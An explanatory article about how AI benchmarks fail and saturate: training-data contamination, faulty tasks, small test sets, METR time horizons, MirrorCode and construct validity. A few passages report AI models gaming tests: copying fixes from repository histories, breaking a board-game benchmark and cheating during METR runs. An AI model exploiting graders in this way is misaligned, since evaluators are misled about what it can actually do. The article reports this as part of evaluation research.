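Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, is more positive about the competition for scores than Goodhart's law would imply. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them badly flawed, yet they have driven progress. Training for a target can produce abilities that are useful well beyond it. In 2012, for instance, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and set off the modern boom in deep learning.

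### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is very vulnerable to it because the tasks are public bug reports from twelve popular Python projects, and the reference answers are the public fixes. Nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. Developers train models on large amounts of public code, so Brand and Denain considered it safe to assume that models had seen the projects and even the bug reports.

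OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a direct test for this. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and change its approach over 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much task-specific information each model produced, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Each model could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given no information about one Django task except its identifier, Gemini produced the new code and line numbers of the fix.

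This is strong evidence that some of the answers were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show how many points the models gained from them. A model that reproduces a fix under persistent questioning may not do so during the test. OpenAI has more direct evidence from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This information was an advantage, although an experienced Django programmer might have known it too.

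Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization affected scores. According to *SWE-bench*, a page in an online guide to the Mythos Preview system card, a Claude model estimated the probability that each fix came from memory, discounting similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any of the models. At the main threshold, this removed 8–15% of the problems and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. However, Anthropic was using its own model to evaluate its own models, and memorization that helped both equally wouldn't affect the gap between them. The analysis is therefore better evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model than that its true score was near 93.9%.

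Another way to measure contamination is to change the questions and see whether scores fall. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same guide, describes this for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about scientific charts. Most of the question-and-answer pairs were in Anthropic's training data, but all the models did slightly better on 100 altered questions than on the originals. So heavy contamination doesn't always raise scores much. Anthropic left out its results on another visual test, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't easily make equivalent questions and so couldn't estimate the effect of contamination.

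### Faulty tasks

A faulty task can raise or lower a score. If the grader rejects correct answers, the highest achievable score falls below 100% and good models cluster just below it. If it accepts wrong answers, scores rise too easily.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked mainly for the first kind. It covered the 138 of 500 tasks that o3, an older reasoning model, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests would run only if the programmer had created a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

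The 59.4% figure is the error rate among tasks that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them, not the rate for the whole benchmark. For example, suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, and a model fails 45 of the faulty tasks and 30 of the sound ones. An audit of its 75 failures would find that 60% were faulty, although the rate for the whole benchmark is 10%. If a better model failed the same 45 faulty tasks but only five sound ones, the audited rate would rise to 90%, even though the benchmark hadn't changed.

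The 82 tasks OpenAI judged faulty are 16.4% of the full set. If its reviewers were right about all of them, the true share is at least that high, since they didn't examine the other 362 tasks. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated a lower share. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, checked 40 and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave about 10%. The two audits examined different failures and used different reviewers, and whether a vague description makes a task unfair is partly a matter of opinion.

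Models can also pass many of the tasks that OpenAI considered faulty. Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, which leaves only about 30 failures, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have remembered some of the fixes or guessed the maintainers' function names, and the reviewers may have been too strict about other tasks. OpenAI had noted that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its audit, but within two months a model scored far higher, so the slow rise did not mean that scores had reached a ceiling.

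OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The next day, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. The most common fault was overly lenient tests, many of which barely checked the requested feature. One task's tests would have failed a correct solution because they came from a version of the project in which the feature had a bug.

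OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. This estimate is much closer to a true error rate than the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified because the screening started from the full set, though it misses any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

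The filter probably missed some lenient tests in particular, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts and a lenient test produces passes. Leniency was the most common fault in the random sample, but the engineers considered it the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so if the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, it passed at least 105 of them.

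Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems, even when experts write them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 had faults in 19 of its 50 problems, a slightly lower rate than the rest. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The old version had therefore understated what models could do.

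In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for such faults. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in safety (42.2%) and medicine (41.5%), where grading often requires more judgment. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the order of some models.

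The overall rate may be too high. Wang and colleagues tested their method, using a slightly older Claude model, against three lists of known faults. Under strict matching, only 41% to 58% of its findings matched a listed fault, though some of the rest were probably real faults missing from the lists. The method also failed to find 17% to 38% of the known faults. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a more selective method, which first uses statistics to find questions that an unusual number of models get wrong. On nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had real faults.

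| Audit | Tasks examined | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified | 40 of the 85 that no leading system solved | 35% of those examined |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 kept failing them | 59.4% of those examined |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | all 731 by filter, 286 in depth | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | all 350 | 42% |
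| Wang and colleagues, 168 benchmarks | 34,285, by an AI model | 25.7% |

Several of these audits would have been too expensive before AI models could do much of the checking, which may be why so many faults came to light in 2026. Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*. This Epoch AI initiative audits benchmarks to provide consistent information on their quality, and labels them as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. It labels SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed".

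### Small test sets

Small tests stop separating good models even if every question is sound. The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. With ordinary standard errors, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by about 21 points, or nine problems, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. Separating a model that scores 92% from one that scores 90% takes nearly 1,600 questions. Few benchmark makers can write that many hard questions, since a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days.

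A model's score depends partly on how people run the test, and adding questions doesn't change that. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on settings such as the wording of the prompt and the amount of randomness in its answers. If two developers use different settings, a difference of a few points between their models may mean very little.

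### Exploiting the grader

A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, by using information or weaknesses in the test environment. Unlike contamination, this happens during the test and doesn't depend on the training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. To prevent this kind of copying, Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. GPT-6 Astra also found what Stewart calls a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

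More capable models are likely to find more of these shortcuts, and reinforcement learning can encourage their use by rewarding whatever passes the check. A high score may then reflect real skill at something the test wasn't meant to measure. We can't infer from these incidents how many points shortcuts usually add, and the number probably varies a great deal between tests.

### Which safeguards help

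Benchmark makers try to extend the life of their tests by keeping the questions private, asking for open-ended answers, or varying the format. Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable association between any of these measures and saturation in the 60 benchmarks they studied. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues' result for private tests is much weaker than it sounds, because they had only 4 private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated. If privacy made no difference, all four private benchmarks would still be unsaturated 6.5% of the time, so even that outcome wouldn't have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The study compared values of a saturation index, which contain more information than a simple count, but four cases are too few to show much by any method. If privacy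 halved the rate of saturation, a study with 56 public benchmarks would need roughly 60 private ones for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in 14 months with nearly all its problems private, which supports the advice not to rely on privacy alone. Privacy can't stop models from actually getting better. Its main benefit is that it makes a high score easier to believe, even if the test saturates as fast as a public one.

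The finding on open-ended answers is more convincing because it comes from comparing two groups of similar age, 31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 that use fixed choices. The comparison of 14 templated tests, which generate questions by filling in a pattern, with 46 others was inconclusive. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of comparable age, but these groups also differed in age, and the researchers treat the result cautiously.

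The association with test size is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of questions. The invented 400-question benchmark that scored 0.84 would score 0.41 if it had 10,000 questions and the same results. Larger tests measure small differences better, so the advice to make them larger is sound even without much support from the regression.

### Real progress and misleading scores

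When a sound test saturates because models have improved, the high scores reflect real ability on what it tests. Training for checkable tasks also produces real improvement, but mostly on those tasks. A high SWE-bench Verified score is therefore a fairly good guide to how well a model will fix small, clearly described bugs in a well-tested Python project, but people with vague requirements or few tests should expect worse results.

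Contamination, lenient tests and exploited graders make models look better than they are. Anthropic's analysis gives a rough idea of how much contamination inflated scores on one benchmark. After Anthropic removed problems suspected of contamination, Mythos Preview kept about three-quarters of its lead over Opus 4.6, so most of that improvement was probably real.

Overly strict tests and wrong answer keys lower scores, as the higher scores on the corrected FrontierMath show. They can also make progress appear to stop once models have correctly answered all the fair questions. Small test sets don't raise or lower scores on average, but they can hide a real difference between two models.

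These errors can also partly cancel out. If an unfair test rejects correct solutions, a model that has memorized the original fix may still pass it, and its total score may then reflect its skill more accurately. But the score also depends partly on the model's training data. On SWE-bench Verified, one model could outscore another of equal skill because it has memorized more of Django's release notes.

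## Harder and longer tests as replacements

Besides repairing and protecting existing tests, benchmark makers try to stay ahead of improving models by using harder problems, less familiar problems, or much longer tasks.

### Harder expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a direct successor to MMLU. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, co-authored the new test, which also covers subjects from chemistry to law (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Several leading models tried to answer each submission before any human reviewed it. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions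 passed this screening. Specialists then reviewed these in two rounds, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

The organisers had removed the expert questions that models could answer, which guaranteed a low score at launch however capable the models were. The score of under 10% in January 2025 was therefore weak evidence about how far models were from expert knowledge.

The filter also concentrates errors, just as faulty tasks made up a large share of the failures that OpenAI audited in SWE-bench Verified. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and models solve 800 of the sound questions but "fail" all 30 faulty ones, the filter leaves 200 questions and the faulty share rises from 3% to 15% before human review begins. Reviewers then have to find those errors in questions so specialised that few people can check them.

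FrontierMath relies more on how its problems were written. Mathematicians contributed new, unpublished problems with definite answers, such as very large whole numbers, that a program could check and that anyone was unlikely to guess. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems for mistakes and ambiguity. Automatic checking makes it easy to grade thousands of attempts, but it covers only the final answer. A model can get full marks by working out a few small cases, spotting a pattern and extending it, even if it can't prove that the pattern holds, as a mathematician would have to do before publishing.

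### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 requires no expert knowledge. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can move in four directions, press an action key or click on a cell. In ls20, one of the first games that ARC Prize released, the player steers a block through a maze. Certain squares change the shape or colour of a key, which has to match a pattern on a door, and a bar of remaining energy shrinks with every move. A new player has to work out all of this by trial and error, and later levels add complications.

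The scoring rule, which squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, rewards players who learn quickly from few experiments. It also makes GPT-6 Astra's scores hard to interpret, because a player close to mastering the games can get the same score as one with large gaps. If Astra finished every level and used the same proportion of extra actions on each, its 62.7% in the Standard harness would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. But it would also score 62.7% if it got full marks on 62.7% of the levels and never finished the rest.

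OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9% score and concludes that the model saturates the benchmark. The two scores differ because the harnesses have different memory features. Memory matters a great deal in these games because a player that forgets what a square did has to test it again, and each repeated test lowers the score. The Standard score is the fairer comparison with other companies' models. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software made for it, but it leaves almost no room to measure a better model in that setup.

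### Adjustable difficulty

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI wanted a kind of task he could make harder almost without limit while keeping the same rules. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program it can run.

One of the simplest programs of this type is dirname, which takes the location of a file and prints the folder that contains it. For "/home/anna/notes.txt" it prints "/home/anna". The documentation may not make clear what happens with "notes.txt" alone, but the model can run the original, see that it prints a single full stop, and write code that does the same. Reproducing an interpreter for a programming language is the same kind of problem with far more cases.

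According to Epoch AI, each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the model's version must reproduce the original's output exactly on every one. The model never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so the model's code can't call it. Epoch AI also told models to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

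In the best-known result, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but they count as failures under the benchmark's rule because they failed on one obscure command for editing dates.

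The strict threshold accounts for some of the room for improvement left on MirrorCode. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when MirrorCode was released, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, and none rebuilt the largest. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so a model could gain many points by fixing a few rare errors in each program.

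Adamczewski had imagined programs ranging from ten lines to the tens of millions in the Linux kernel. The largest he described on Epoch AI's podcast had about 100,000 lines, and models had learned to solve many of the early tasks while he was still building the benchmark. The leaderboard has already dropped the small programs. It uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, and gives every model three attempts of up to seven days at each of the 30 tasks. If every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, a model's 90 attempts would cost about $22,600. A single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600.

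The original programs are mostly open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others they did show signs of having memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. A more basic limit is that the original program specifies everything the new one should do, so using larger programs makes the task longer without testing whether a model can decide what to build.

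### How METR measures time horizons

A percentage score on MirrorCode can't easily be compared with one on another test. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people.

METR first pays programmers to do the tasks without AI. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, programmers in the original study earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one programmer two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. If nobody succeeded, METR estimates the length.

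Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to their results. The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.

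Suppose a model completes 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. A curve with H = 4 hours and b = 0.6 fits these results and predicts the success rate at other task lengths.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The model's 50% horizon is four hours. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which success is four times as likely as failure. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386, by the slope puts this horizon 2.31 doublings below four hours, at about 48 minutes. Someone who can easily check the work and try again may care about the 50% horizon, but someone who needs the work to be right the first time should use the 80% horizon or a stricter threshold.

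Both figures measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on a program that might take a person months, and a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

According to Lee's summary, the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

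### How reliable the horizons are

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. If those times were all too high or too low by as much as individual programmers typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours could then be about 5 hours or about 28. METR's average also leaves out failed human attempts. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some programmers fail.

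But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Multiplying all the human times by the same number scales every model's horizon by that number but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, those tasks would look too short, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data. Witkin objects more generally in *Against the METR graph* that the programmers were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

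The logarithmic scale raises a separate problem, since a task that takes people ten times as long may not be much harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the flat range, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. This doesn't apply to the later rise from 3 to 12 hours, which was outside that range.

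### How METR's suite ran out

The time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can only measure it with tasks that some models fail. If a model solves nearly every task, the results put a good lower limit on its time horizon but almost no upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

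The suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes more than 30 hours, so METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. It first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The 12 hours now on METR's chart probably reflects a later correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a statistical mistake had raised recent models' 50% horizons, and that fixing it lowered them by up to 20%.

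The choice of curve also affects both horizons. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives could cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon. For the invented model above, the largest changes would lower the 50% horizon from 4 hours to 2.6 hours and raise the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about 1.6 hours. The two horizons would then differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 5, which would substantially change a reader's impression of how consistent the model is.

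Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR gave three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and didn't consider them robust. The scoring rule can make a large difference. Suppose a model honestly solves 23% of the sixteen-hour tasks and passes another 30% by exploiting the grader. Its success rate is 23% if exploits count as failures, 53% if they count as successes, and 33% if METR discards those runs. Counting exploits as successes would put the 50% horizon beyond sixteen hours, where the suite has few tasks.

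METR published a successor to this analysis on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

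Even so, the designs had improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can apparently meet METR's minimum standard even if METR's staff wouldn't use it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and researchers can't calculate a doubling time from a few verbal grades.

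METR had already moved some of its work away from large suites. In its pre-release test of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Evaluators can learn a lot about how a model works from five demanding tasks, but five are far too few to fit a reliable curve.

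### What a saturated test can still show

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that replacing a test as soon as models reach top scores also throws away information. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent must use the code and data from a scientific paper to reproduce specified results. The agent has to install the right software and work out which scripts to run, with only the project's introductory file as a guide.

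Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the tasks and shortcuts in 20 by going through the logs of high-scoring agents. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to run into a wrong reference answer or discover that a result was already in one of the supplied files. The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, making a set of 39 called CORE-Bench v1.1.

The corrected test was saturated as well. The best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. Yet the results still contained large differences between harnesses, which Nadgir and colleagues call scaffolds:

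| Model | Harness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCode | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | Codex CLI | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | CORE-Agent | 51.3% |

The CORE-Agent harness produced both the best score in the study, with Opus 4.6, and the worst, with GPT-5.4. A company that chose the harness at the top of the leaderboard and combined it with a model it already used could therefore get poor results, so it would have to test the combination.

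Agents with statistically indistinguishable accuracy also differed in efficiency and reliability. Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, each solving 37 of the 39 tasks on an average run. If the first always fails the same two, its users can learn which tasks to do themselves. The second agent's users would have to check everything if it fails different tasks each time, although running it twice and comparing the answers would expose many of its mistakes.

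Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Those with an AI agent took less than half as long. A fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit unfinished, while every session with AI ended in time. The true speedup was therefore probably larger, since the unfinished attempts would have taken more than three hours. An accuracy score could not have measured this speedup, although the experiment covered only one kind of work.

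These extra measurements are most useful to people choosing or improving a system for a task it can already do. They don't help much to show how much harder a task the best model could manage.

### Whether benchmarks are doomed

The case for pessimism is that harder tests take more and more money and time to build and run. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Running the models is slow too. According to The Information, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a conference panel that models may soon work "for weeks or indefinitely", and that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. METR already skips some model releases because of limited capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier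 AI Models*.

Longer tasks take longer to create, and more money can't fully solve that. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, observed that if models' time horizons keep doubling, at some point nobody can make long enough tasks quickly enough. If horizons double every four months, a model at 16 hours would reach 160 hours in about 13 months. A full-time programmer can complete a 160-hour task in four weeks, so METR could still keep up. But if a task takes a person four months, the best models' horizon would double before the first programmer finished. Hiring more people would let METR time more tasks at once, but each task would take just as long. Becker said METR was working on ways around this, though that work was at an early stage.

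MirrorCode avoids the delay by estimating how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it. These estimates are uncertain, and the one for gotree ranges from 2 to 17 weeks.

Greg Burnham and Adamczewski accept on Epoch AI's podcast that good benchmarks are getting more expensive, but they don't think the expense will put an end to them. Adamczewski expects the information from benchmarks to become more valuable as their cost rises, since a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue, which makes even a benchmark costing millions of dollars look small. This is a good argument that society can afford such benchmarks, but the companies with the most money also have an interest in the results.

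Burnham also argues that a saturated test can still be useful. Even if models score 100% on the day it is released, people learn that the models can do something that was in doubt when the project began. He is right that this is useful. A company that wants to hand over precisely specified programming work to AI would learn a lot from a perfect score on MirrorCode. That score would be less useful to safety researchers, who need an upper limit on what a model can do.

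To reduce the risk of wasting six months, Burnham recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the full test, and publishing small tests early. Adamczewski says that some of the work can be divided among more people, and that AI speeds up much of the rest. When pressed for a number, he guessed that AI made him twice as fast, but noted that people are bad at estimating such speedups.

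The speedup applies mainly to writing code, which is only part of the process of making a benchmark. Both men say that models are poor at choosing good tasks, and METR's result on AI-designed evaluations supports them. Finding suitable problems is the main bottleneck for Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Burnham thought it might take six months to three years, probably closer to three, before someone could simply ask an AI for a benchmark in a given field.

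His broadest argument is that a benchmark is always available as long as models fail at something people want done. If someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still can't, that task can go into a test. Test makers are therefore unlikely to run out of material soon. But tasks chosen because today's model fails them have the same selection problem as Humanity's Last Exam, and someone still has to decide what counts as success. That is easy when a program must print the right output, but METR's evaluation designs had to be judged by professional evaluation designers.

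## The gap between test scores and useful work

Pachocki would replace benchmarks with two measures, economic impact and new discoveries, on the premise that a model can score high on a test and still be unable to do what people think the test measures. If that were false, harder tests would be enough. Leaked answers and faulty graders can cause this gap, but it can also occur when every question is sound and the model answers without cheating.

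### From answering science questions to doing science

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They can't directly observe an AI model's scientific ability either, so a test score can only be evidence of it.

People often describe GPQA Diamond as a test of PhD-level science and conclude that a model with a high score can do PhD-level science. For that to follow, all of these have to be true:

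1. **The model worked out the answers.** It could instead have seen the questions in training, or eliminated three of the four options without understanding the last one.
2. **It can answer new questions of the same kind.**
3. **The questions represent the subject.** Psychologists call this content validity. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, and only questions with an agreed answer.
4. **Answering questions is most of what scientists do.** They also choose the questions, design experiments and decide which odd results to pursue.
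5. **The ability holds up in real conditions,** with equipment, colleagues and months of work. This is ecological validity.

The invented question about a weak acid supplied the pH. A chemist who needs the acid's dissociation constant has to measure the pH, and a badly calibrated electrode might read 3.3 instead of 3.0. The result would be about a quarter of the true value, even if the chemist's calculation was correct. Thousands of correct answers to such questions wouldn't show whether a model would check the electrode's calibration.

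On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham argues that a benchmark score can safely be used to infer how a model will do on new questions of the same kind, unless its developer has trained on the test. He takes a high GPQA score to mean that a model can solve self-contained graduate-level problems, and would leave listeners to work out how much that helps a scientist. This reading is sensible, and much more modest than saying the model can do "PhD-level science".

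Exam scores predict practical skill better in people than in language models because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who can answer hard chemistry questions has usually spent years in laboratories, so an examiner can infer practical skills that the exam didn't test. A language model may have learned the same answers from text alone, which makes that inference much weaker.

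### How benchmark makers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how carefully researchers make such inferences by reviewing 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and the others from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and an AI model reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

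Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. When comparing models, 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want as evidence. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the most direct way to check whether a score means anything outside the test.

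Taking benchmark questions from a convenient source can also limit what the scores measure. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

These percentages describe what researchers wrote about their benchmarks. A test can be valid even if its makers never explained why. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, to be generally valid for primary-school mathematics, but object to treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. The reviewers' judgments were only moderately consistent. On 46 papers that two people assessed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

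The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends too early to include Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath Tier 4. It therefore provides good evidence that academic benchmark makers often neglected construct validity, but little evidence about the tests that now feature in product launches.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

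METR measured the gap directly for SWE-bench Verified. In a real project, the maintainers responsible for the code read each proposed fix and decide whether to merge it, so passing automatic tests is not enough. METR paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would in their normal work. The fixes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The benchmark's automatic grader had passed 265 of them. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the grader was rejecting good work.

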